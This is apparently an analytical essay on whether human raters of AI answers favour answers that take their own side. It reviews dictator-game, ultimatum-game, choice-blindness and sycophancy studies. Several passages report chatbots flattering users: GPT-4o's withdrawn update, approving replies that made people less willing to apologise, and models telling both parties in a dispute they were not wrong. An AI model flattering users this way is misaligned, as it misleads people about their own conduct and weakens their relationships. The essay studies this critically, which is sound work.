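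PluriHarms also reports that dropping the least consistent raters flipped the verdicts on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The less consistent half of raters rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by over 13 points on average. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that much.

These raters may not have been confused. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to that person's baseline. But some prompts about privacy are more harmful than others, and a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gave 100 to every prompt on the theme would look perfectly consistent. The repeated greetings and reworded prompts are better evidence that some ratings don't reflect a stable opinion.

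*Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research that treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or differing values rather than error. That view is a good reason not to discard a rater for disagreeing with the majority, but it doesn't easily explain why one person would score the same greeting 10 and then 100.

The rival explanation is also more compatible with self-serving bias than it seems. If people make up judgments from whatever comes to mind, a rater with a stake is likely to think of considerations that suit him. The man with the quarrel may have no settled view on how frank a chatbot should be, which could make it easier for him to decide this one was too harsh. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this, since they weren't studying raters with a stake.

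### Reasons for a choice nobody made

If a company asks raters to explain their choices in order to catch biased ones, the explanations may be unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far they can be trusted by adapting an earlier psychology experiment. In that experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps, and many defended a choice they hadn't made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

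Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or which side of the screen this one had been on.

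The raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. One rater, comparing answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, had chosen the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Other explanations fitted the original choice, and some were too vague to fit either answer in particular.

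Some raters noticed the swap but did not object. Eleven raters objected at least once, and another nine never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Two language models classified the raters' explanations, counting one as an objection only if it explicitly said that this was the wrong answer. A paid worker who suspected a glitch but wanted to get on with the job would therefore have counted as having missed the swap.

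Wu takes the result as evidence that raters' preferences are unstable, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The raters chose before the swap, and nobody asked them to choose again. They may have had good reasons at the time and forgotten them. These raters agreed with the original HH-RLHF choices only 56.1 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, which is better evidence of weak preferences.

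The result casts more doubt on written explanations. If people can sincerely justify an answer they rejected moments earlier, their justifications are poor evidence of why they chose an answer. A bad explanation also wouldn't be evidence of self-interest, since Wu's raters had nothing to gain from either answer.

People seem to notice more swaps when they have views of their own. Wu cites an earlier experiment on moral and political attitudes in which participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps. The man with the quarrel would probably object if a page listed his vote as being for the answer that blamed him. But if nobody swapped anything, he could fluently explain his vote for answer A, and he might leave out that he enjoyed reading it.

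### Telling a stake from a habit

When raters have room to interpret their instructions but nothing to gain, their choices can still reflect noise or habit. A rater with no opinion may pick almost at random. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "kind" will favour warm answers whoever asked the question, which tilts the data in one direction. Self-interest can also produce a steady tilt, so a tilt alone doesn't show that anyone was self-serving. For example, the less consistent PluriHarms raters leaned towards calling prompts harmless, though they had no obvious reason to want that.

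Researchers can identify noise by showing raters the same pair twice, since a rater influenced by habit or a personal stake should mostly make the same choice again. To separate habit from stake, they would need both the person who asked the question and strangers to rate the same answers. It would also help to compare open pairs, where the principles conflict or are silent, with settled pairs, where the principles agree that the user needs correcting. The made-up figures below show the percentage of raters who pick the answer that sides with the user.

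| | Open pair, strangers | Open pair, user | Settled pair, strangers | Settled pair, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Habit of favouring warmth | 65 | 65 | 30 | 30 |
| Stake, no excuse needed | 50 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Stake and an excuse | 50 | 70 | 20 | 25 |

Users and strangers vote alike if only noise or habit affects their votes, but users with a stake side with themselves more often than strangers do. If users simply vote for what they like, this gap should be as wide on pairs the principles settle as on pairs they leave open. Moral wiggle room implies that users need an excuse, so the gap should shrink when the principles leave no room for one. In the last row, it falls from 20 points on open pairs to 5 on settled ones.

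Even that pattern could have an innocent cause. The man may know that his sister has forgotten every family birthday for ten years but not have bothered to type it. He would then have a better reason than any stranger to pick answer A, and his knowledge would matter most in the cases that the principles leave open. Researchers could rule out this explanation by randomly giving some raters a stake, because raters with and without a stake would then know the same things on average.

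## How people behave when their choices train an AI

Two groups of researchers have studied how people choose between sums of money when they know an AI will learn from their choices, and the results seem to conflict. Students in Frankfurt were more selfish when their choices made up only part of an AI's training data. In experiments run from Washington University in St. Louis, people gave up money, apparently to teach an AI to be fair.

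The disagreement matters because the case against human ratings assumes that people stay self-serving when they know an AI will learn from them.

### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had students at Goethe University Frankfurt play a long dictator game online. The students first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by searching grids of zeros and ones for particular sequences. The computer then paired them and made one member of each pair the dictator. Both had done the same tedious work, so the dictator had no better claim to the money than the receiver.

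The dictator made 30 choices, each between two ways of dividing points with the same receiver. Option X never paid the dictator less than option Y. In some rounds X was also better for the receiver, so the most revealing rounds are those where the dictator earned more from X and the receiver earned more from Y. The computer picked one of the 30 rounds at random and paid both players accordingly.

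In a 31st round, which made up about half of their pay, an algorithm chose. It was a random forest, which here combined the votes of ten simple decision trees. It learned from the earlier choices and predicted which of two new options the dictator would have picked, and the players received whatever that option paid. When the researchers tested such forests on choices held back from training, the predictions were right 84 per cent of the time. The dictators knew how the 31st round would work before they made their first choice.

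What differed between the groups was whose choices trained the algorithm.

| Who trained the AI | Dictators in the group | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| One dictator, for their own pair | 34 | 66.0% |
| One dictator, for a pair of strangers | 30 | 68.5% |
| Two dictators, with half the data each | 34 | 80.1% |
| A hundred dictators, with 1% of the data each | 29 | 80.3% |

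Dictators who supplied 1 per cent of the training data chose the selfish option 14 percentage points more often than those who supplied all the training data for their own pair's AI. The paper's standard errors imply that the true difference could be between about 3 and 26 points.

Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much a typical dictator in each group cared about the receiver's money. In their model, a dictator who has more than the receiver tries to maximise

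(1 − β) × own payoff + β × receiver's payoff

The estimate of β was 0.39 for sole trainers and 0.25 for dictators who supplied 1 per cent. At 0.39, a dictator will give up €1 if the receiver gains more than about €1.50, while at 0.25 the receiver has to gain about €3.

### Responsibility or lost income

Sole trainers and 1 per cent trainers differed in their financial incentives as well as their responsibility. A sole trainer who chose selfishly could profit twice, once if the computer picked that round for payment and again when the algorithm imitated the choice. A 1 per cent trainer had almost no influence on the 31st payment, and might have taken more in the first 30 rounds to make up for it.

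People might not reason this way. Sole training doubles both what a generous choice costs the dictator and what the receiver gains, so someone who weighs the two at a fixed rate would make the same choice in both groups. But people may not use a fixed rate, and the dictators who trained an AI for strangers provide a check.

These dictators could not affect their own 31st payment, which came from an algorithm somebody else had trained, but each of them alone determined what the AI would do to another pair. If lost income made people selfish, they should have behaved like the 1 per cent trainers; if a lack of responsibility did, they should have behaved like the dictators who trained their own pair's AI alone. They chose the selfish option 68.5 per cent of the time, much closer to the sole trainers' 66.0 per cent than to the 1 per cent trainers' 80.3 per cent.

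Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility, not incentives, explains the difference. Their claim about incentives is less well supported. The groups had 30 and 34 people, so training for strangers instead of oneself could have made people up to 15 points more selfish, or 10 points less, without the experiment reliably detecting it. A better test is to compare people who trained for strangers directly with the 1 per cent trainers, since the two groups had nearly the same financial incentives. They differed by about 12 points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 23. Responsibility therefore probably matters, but a few different students could easily have made the evidence less clear.

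The results also call for caution because the main differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level once the researchers controlled for gender, age, studying economics and how far along the students were. For the group with two trainers, they recruited 61 dictators and analysed the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups. This was a sensible way to keep the groups comparable, but it was not the sample they had preregistered. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) reach the same conclusion about responsibility in the *European Economic Review* version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, and add that the effect does not depend on whether the choices also affect other people.

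### Sharing with one person or with ninety-nine

Dictators who shared the training with one other person were as selfish as those who shared it with 99. If people cared in proportion to their influence, the first group should have been about halfway between the second group and the sole trainers. Perhaps sharing the blame with even one person is enough to make people more selfish, as it seemed to be in the original game with two dictators. But the groups are too small to rule out a gradual decline in generosity, and the two-trainer version also differed in that the algorithm's choice paid a bonus to the other dictator's pair.

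Klockmann and colleagues connect their result to the bystander effect, in which people are slower to help in an emergency when others are there who could. A bystander can hope that somebody else will step in, but nobody else could in the first 30 rounds of the Frankfurt game. A 1 per cent trainer who took the selfish option was as likely as a sole trainer to cost her receiver money in the round that the computer picked. Only her responsibility for the 31st round was smaller. But because the same choices affected her receiver and trained the algorithm, she could not be generous to her receiver while training the algorithm to be selfish. With less reason to set the algorithm a good example, she also treated her receiver worse.

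The dictators' beliefs about each other are harder to interpret. In the three groups where other people's data affected the dictator's pay, dictators guessed what an AI trained by others would choose in three test cases. For each extra selfish choice they predicted, they chose selfishly about 9 percentage points more often themselves. The link was strongest among those who trained for strangers, at 13.5 points, and weakest among the 1 per cent trainers, at 5 points, though the 5-point link could be due to chance. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people who know they aren't decisive don't need to believe that others are selfish to excuse themselves. But the difference between these groups could also be due to chance, and selfish people may just expect others to be like them.

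Real raters usually supply a small share of the data too. If InstructGPT's contractors had divided the work evenly, each would have supplied about 2.5 per cent. On Chatbot Arena in early 2024, a voter's average share was around 0.001 per cent. A voter there can truthfully tell himself that his vote will make almost no difference.

Everyone whose choices train the AI can reason that their own share of the data is small. If each of a hundred dictators becomes more selfish because her choices are only 1 per cent of the data, the AI learns from a hundred people who are all more selfish than they would have been alone. Adding more raters can't average out the added selfishness, because the size of the group causes it.

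### When other people will live with the result

Telling raters that their choices will affect future users might restore a sense of responsibility. A companion study by the same three economists, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), tried something similar. It used the same 30 choices, kept the same 34 sole trainers as its baseline, and added four new groups of 30 to 34 student dictators.

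Dictators in one of these groups learned that their choices would also supply half the training data for an AI that would decide for a future pair. This made no detectable difference to their behaviour. When interests conflicted, they took the selfish option 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent in the baseline. The groups were too small to rule out a modest reduction in selfishness, but the figures show no sign of one.

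In another group, dictators would also receive half of what the AI gave the future dictator, and their receivers half of what it gave the future receiver. The selfish share was 73.0 per cent, again not significantly different from the baseline.

Dictators chose less selfishly when the AI's choice for a future pair might reduce their own payment. The researchers kept the future pair and the later payment, but added a 50 per cent chance that the dictator would get the future *receiver's* half instead. The selfish share fell from 73.0 to 48.4 per cent, and dictators took about 40 per cent longer over each choice. In another group, which had no future pair, the dictator and receiver might swap payments in their own 31st round. The selfish share in that group was 58.2 per cent, not clearly lower than the baseline.

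Some of this is self-interest, since a dictator who might end up with the receiver's share has a reason to teach the AI to be kind to receivers. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that the possible swap with the future pair would lead a purely selfish person to put a weight of 0.1 on the receiver's money. The estimated weight rose by 0.16 when the dictator had more than the receiver, and by 0.29 when the dictator had less. The first increase is close enough to 0.1 that the difference could be chance, but the second is harder to explain by money alone. The researchers compare the situation to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

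This suggests that a notice saying "your vote will affect other families" would have little effect on the man who quarrelled with his sister. Imagining her asking the same chatbot about him might have more.

### Paying to teach an AI fairness

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

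All the participants were responders and were recruited through Prolific. Each saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 from a $10 pot, half from another person and half from an AI. The researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, and told another 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected significantly more of the unfair offers, and the two groups accepted fair offers equally often. Based on the test statistics, the difference on unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

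These people may have rejected unfair offers only to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment therefore had three groups: 127 people who would meet the AI they trained, 107 who knew that only other people would meet it, and 101 who heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the group that heard nothing about training, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. People who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves.

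Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 per cent of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round came up, or about 0.6 of a cent on average. They acknowledge that people might care less about fairness if more money were at stake. They also point out that people who trained an AI for others might have hoped that others would do the same for them.

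Some of the effect may also come from participants feeling watched or guessing what the researchers wanted to see. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", while the control group saw neither.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), the same researchers report five experiments with this game. People again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they would benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers then invited people back to play and told them no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers.

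Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour had become a habit. It also casts doubt on the original motive, since people who reject low offers only to improve an AI should stop when no AI is learning. Kool, one of the researchers, told the university that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment might only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

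*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three later experiments that make the generous explanation look even weaker. Participants trained an AI that would respond to offers, either their own or other participants'. To earn as much as possible, they should have accepted low offers, both to take the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. This is hard to explain as a plan to make money or to protect other people, because the AI would be the one receiving the offers. Treiman and colleagues think participants relied on intuition instead of working out the consequences.

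### Why both results can be right

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. In Frankfurt, every dictator knew that an AI would learn from the choices, and the groups differed in how much of the responsibility they had. In St. Louis, some people knew about the training and others didn't. It could easily be true that people behave better when they know they are training an AI, but that the improvement is smaller when they share the job.

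The Frankfurt experiments had no control group of dictators whose choices didn't train an AI, so the 14-point difference has two possible explanations. Perhaps people normally take the selfish option about 66 per cent of the time in these games, and sharing the training gives them an excuse to take it more often. Or perhaps they normally take it about 80 per cent of the time, and only those who train an AI alone make an effort to be less selfish.

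Some evidence supports the second reading. Klockmann and colleagues remark that their sole trainers were kinder than people usually are in such experiments, because they put some positive weight on the receiver's money even when the receiver already had more. For the 1 per cent trainers, the estimated weight was slightly below zero. The second reading would also fit the results from St. Louis. Treiman and colleagues told people there that their own responses would train an AI and, as far as the published design shows, didn't mention anyone else's, so participants may well have imagined being the AI's only teacher.

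The first reading gives more reason to worry about crowds of raters, because it implies that a crowd makes people more selfish than usual, while on the second it just returns them to normal. But the second is enough to support the argument about human ratings, which is that knowing about the training doesn't *remove* self-serving behaviour. The dictators who knew they were supplying 1 per cent of the data still took the selfish option four times in five.

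The results can also coexist because rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game differs from being generous in a dictator game. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up that $2 to punish a proposer who treated him unfairly, and the proposer loses $8. A generous dictator gives up money so that someone else does better. People could be quick to teach an AI that nobody should cheat them, but slow to teach it that they shouldn't take advantage of others. Treiman and colleagues say they don't know whether their finding would hold in a dictator game.

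### The nearest match to a rater

The dictators who supplied 1 per cent of the data are the participants most like paid raters, who know that they are training an AI and that many other people are too. The responders who trained an AI for others resemble paid raters in a different way, since a rater may never use the model that learns from a particular rating. But these responders had no reason to think their influence was tiny.

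Neither set of experiments closely matches a contractor's situation. A contractor has a small share of the responsibility and trains the AI mainly for strangers, and no group in the experiments combined those two conditions. The dictators who trained an AI for strangers were also dividing money between themselves and a receiver, whereas most contractors have no selfish option. If contractors feel less responsible because thousands of others are also rating, they are more likely to check fewer facts than to act selfishly.

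An ordinary user who votes on answers about his own life is more tempted to be self-serving, but he may not be thinking about training at all. In that case he resembles the St. Louis control group and misses any good effect of knowing that an AI will learn from him.

The dictators also didn't have to judge anything. They could see exactly how many points each option would give each player, so they had no need to persuade themselves that X was better, as a self-serving rater might.

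It is therefore risky to assume that wanting to teach fairness would protect the data. The man who quarrelled with his sister already thinks she treated him unfairly. If someone reminded him that a chatbot would learn from his vote, he might feel a duty to teach it that people who forget their father's birthday dinner should apologise, and so vote for answer A with more conviction. Neither group of researchers has tested a case like his, where people disagree about what is fair and one of them trains the AI.

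## Whether preference datasets favour answers that take the user's side

If self-serving bias gets into preference datasets, the winning answers should take the user's side more often than the losing ones, including when the user was wrong. This can be checked because approval is visible in the text. When a man who quarrelled with his sister votes on answers to his own question about it, he benefits from an answer that approves of what he did, and anyone who reads both answers can see which one approved. Most other things a rater can gain, such as saving time or winning a bet, can't be seen in the answers.

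The claim that ratings reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They labelled the answers in HH-RLHF by their linguistic features, then used a regression to find which features were associated with the raters' choices. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, users tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs.

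Two years later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after the public complained that it flattered people. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that these can favour agreeable answers. Users rate answers to their own questions, so this is the kind of rating where the rater is most likely to have a stake in the answer. But OpenAI made other changes in the same update, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

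### People who hear that they were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided this person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Some participants read a reply that approved of the person's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with the forum.

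In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Approving replies made participants feel more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 points in their own. Participants also became less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34 and 1.04 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in their own. Telling them that a reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to either result.

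Participants still thought the approving answers were better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version that covers two of the three experiments, approving answers scored 0.64 points higher for quality in the imagined disputes and 0.46 points higher in people's own conflicts, about 9 per cent in both cases. People were also more inclined to use the approving chatbot again.

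Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so these are differences between groups. A rater in a preference dataset sees two answers together, which might make the flattery more obvious or the criticism more unpleasant.

The comparison in the live chats was also lopsided. The researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. They had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict, such as leaving somebody out or getting involved in someone else's business, and no forum had judged the details. Some of these people had presumably done nothing wrong and were right to rate the chatbot lower. The answer that tells the man his anger was understandable but he should call his sister is much gentler than the disapproving chatbot, so the 0.46 points don't reliably predict how he would rate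 it.

The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point. The forum had judged the person to be at fault, and the researchers had GPT-4o write the disapproving replies in the style of the approving ones, so better writing doesn't easily explain the 0.64-point difference. But the participants had less at stake, because the quarrel wasn't theirs. If a personal stake were the main cause, the difference would probably be larger when people discussed their own lives. It was slightly smaller, although the margins of error overlap and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

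Persuasion may explain part of the difference. Participants who read the approving reply came to believe that they were right, and people who believe that will naturally give a high rating to a reply that agrees with them. A stranger who read the same reply might have been persuaded too. Neither experiment had outsiders judge the answers, so it is unknown how much of the preference they would have shared.

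People didn't seem to notice the flattery. They called the approving chatbot "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned its objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one. The approving chatbot's messages were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Users who pick answers like these are therefore less likely to encounter the other side, even if they don't avoid it themselves.

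### Reassurance and hedging in advice datasets

Cheng and several of the same researchers had also looked for this preference in existing datasets, in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the image of ourselves that we want other people to accept. An answer can protect a user's face by reassuring them or by avoiding bluntness. The researchers found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and had GPT-4o label the preferred and rejected answers.

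The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation (reassurance and empathy) and more indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions. They were no more likely to offer only coping advice, such as taking a deep breath, or to accept the user's framing. For instance, one user wanted to become more fearless after nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. An answer that accepts this framing gives tips for becoming fearless, while one that challenges it might point out that the fear is keeping the user alive.

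The later version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), raised the number of advice queries to 1,445 and added a random sample of 10,000 answer pairs from HH-RLHF. The pattern is the same. The table shows how often answers had each feature.

| | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
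| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences are small, and there is none for accepting the user's framing, the feature closest to taking the user's side. An answer that accepted the man's framing would treat the quarrel as a question of what his sister owes him. Validation and indirectness are largely about manner. The answer that finds him partly at fault is also partly validating, because it calls his anger understandable. An answer that hedges about everything is indirect, but it won't tell him that his sister owes him an apology.

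About 7 per cent of the queries in the first version came from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by AI models, but that is too few to matter much. A more serious problem is that neither version checks whether the reassurance was deserved. Someone whose father has just died should get more sympathy than someone who has just insulted his sister, and a rater who prefers the kinder answer in the first case isn't biased.

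Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models were flattering users or giving a consistent moral opinion. They took 1,591 disputes in which an online forum had sided with the person who posted, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the 11 models tested told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of the disputes. One would expect this from a model trained on votes from people on both sides of a dispute, each favouring answers that took their own side.

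The result doesn't show that raters caused the behaviour. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68 per cent for the smallest Llama model, so companies' other choices probably matter a great deal, whatever the raters contributed.

### Grading the user as well as the answer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to determine whether agreeing with the user was warranted. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. This left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment.

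A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did the grading. It first labelled each claim the user had made. A claim could be valid, partially valid, invalid (the evidence refutes it), unsupported, contested (reasonable people disagree), a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable, like "my boss yelled at me today". It then placed each answer's response to the claim on a scale from 0 to 6:

0. strong challenge
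1. soft challenge
2. clarifying questions
3. neutral
4. omission, which means leaving out a concern that the answer should have raised
5. implicit validation
6. explicit validation

One of the group's test cases involves a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings. One answer sympathises and adds that the landlord "made his choices", which endorses the plan. Another sympathises just as warmly, but recommends a single honest review and explains that reviews from several accounts would be fake. The second answer counts as a strong challenge, so the scale is at least meant to measure an answer's position rather than its tone.

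To compare the datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated a margin, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher on this scale than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it scored lower. A margin of zero means the more agreeable answer won as often as it lost. Each choice in Community Alignment was between four answers, so the group counted it as three comparisons.

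| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The margin depends partly on how often the two answers tie, meaning that they are equally agreeable. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. Raters in the first two datasets therefore favoured agreement about equally, and HH-RLHF has the larger margin only because its answers tied less often.

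Much of this lean towards the user was deserved. In 8.5 per cent of Chatbot Arena's pairs, exactly one answer challenged a user who didn't deserve it, and that answer lost about three times in four. In 19.7 per cent, exactly one answer agreed with a user who needed correcting, and that answer won 55 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in HH-RLHF and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters, at least, seem to dislike undeserved criticism much more than they like undeserved agreement.

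Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users are usually right, answers that agree with them usually win for good reasons, and a reward model could still come to associate agreement itself with reward. The model would then be generalising incorrectly from honest ratings rather than learning a self-serving bias from them.

### The Chatbot Arena exception

The margins look very different when the user makes a bad moral claim.

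| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF's raters favoured agreement much less when the user's moral claim was invalid than when it was contested. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against agreement with invalid claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the claim was invalid.

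The man's claim that he did nothing wrong would probably count as contested. Agreeing with him is not clearly a mistake, so the margin of 19.6 in that row is weaker evidence of bias than the 23.4 below it.

The 23.4 margin is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each group of comparisons in the table contains more than 100. If this group had just over 100 and half were ties, the true margin could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 36. With 1,000 comparisons, the range would be about 19 to 28. The 23.4 is also the largest of the 22 margins in that breakdown, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too large.

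The grading adds more uncertainty. When the group repeated it with two other language models, any two graders agreed only 54 to 61 per cent of the time on whether the first answer was more agreeable, the second was, or they tied. The overall margins still leaned the same way, ranging from 8.6 to 10.2 for Chatbot Arena, 7.1 to 10.6 for HH-RLHF, and 1.5 to 3.4 for Community Alignment. This supports the direction of the lean, but the check covered only the overall margins, not the one for invalid moral claims.

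On 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators 92 per cent of the time when judging whether an answer had wrongly agreed with the user. All 24 of its mistakes were objections to answers that the annotators accepted. If it is similarly strict about users, some of the "invalid" moral claims may be more defensible than the label suggests, and the voters who liked answers agreeing with those claims may be less biased than they appear.

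### Whether the exception is self-serving

If the 23.4 figure is roughly right, self-serving bias would explain it well. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Many people would like to hear that they treated their sister fairly, but hardly anyone needs a chatbot's approval for a factual belief such as the height of a mountain.

The grader also recorded how open each user seemed to criticism. For unverifiable claims on Chatbot Arena, the margin was 17.2 when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation, and 5.3 when the user invited criticism. For users who invited criticism and had made an invalid claim of any kind, the margin was −3.5, meaning they slightly preferred the answer that agreed with them less. Users who badly want approval have more to gain from it, and they seem to vote for it more.

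Yet defensive users also favoured agreement more than open users did when the user was right, by 21.8 against 13.4. A user who opens with "I know what I'm talking about" and is correct would be annoyed by an answer that argues. The two groups were also different people asking different questions, so something other than openness may explain why they voted differently.

The other two datasets make the self-serving explanation harder to accept. Their raters also wrote many of their own prompts, so if writing the question were enough to create the bias, it should have appeared there. The explanation could still hold if the crowdworkers mostly had invented problems and the visitors to Chatbot Arena had real ones, but the data can't show whether this was so. One result hints at such a difference. As claims became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 on Chatbot Arena but fell from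 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The visitors may have wanted approval more when the stakes were higher, while the crowdworkers took more care.

The prompts differ in other ways. People visit Chatbot Arena partly to see what the models will do, and some of the invalid moral claims may be provocations. A visitor might type an outrageous rant about his neighbours to see which model plays along, then vote against the one that lectures him because it spoiled the joke, not to protect his self-respect.

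The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, whereas one model wrote all four answers in a Community Alignment comparison. If the model that writes better also agrees with users more, a voter who cares only about the writing will seem to favour agreement.

Politeness could have a similar effect. A soft challenge scores one point higher than a strong one, so a voter who prefers a tactful correction to a blunt one adds to the margin even though neither answer took the voter's side. A general preference for politeness should raise the margin for every kind of claim, but on Chatbot Arena the margins are much higher in the two moral rows than in the factual ones. Politeness could still explain that difference, because people may find a blunt correction more offensive when it concerns their morals than when it concerns a date. Cheng and colleagues' imagined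 disputes suggest that approval has some appeal apart from politeness, because both kinds of reply had the same style.

The raters differ too, though nationality is probably not the reason. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries, but its overall margin was only 0.7 among raters assigned English. Its American raters had a margin of +5.0 for contested moral claims and −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves, where they tended to pick answers that questioned a flattering self-image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may matter more. Someone on Chatbot Arena may vote for whatever they like, while a paid rater in a project about human values may think harder about what a chatbot ought to say.

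Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between Chatbot Arena and the other datasets. The 23.4 is consistent with self-serving rating, but also with bored visitors, uneven models and a dislike of moralising answers.

### The same answers, without the stake

The easiest useful test would be to take the Chatbot Arena conversations that contain invalid moral claims and show the same pairs of answers to strangers, so that the prompts, the writing and the politeness would be identical. If strangers also favoured the agreeable answers by about 23 points, there would be no need to suppose that the users who wrote the prompts were protecting themselves. If the strangers' margin was close to zero, something about having written the prompt must matter.

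The strangers would have to be similar to the visitors, or the difference between visitors and paid raters would affect the comparison again. The site could avoid this by asking each visitor to vote on two pairs of answers, one about their own problem and one about somebody else's.

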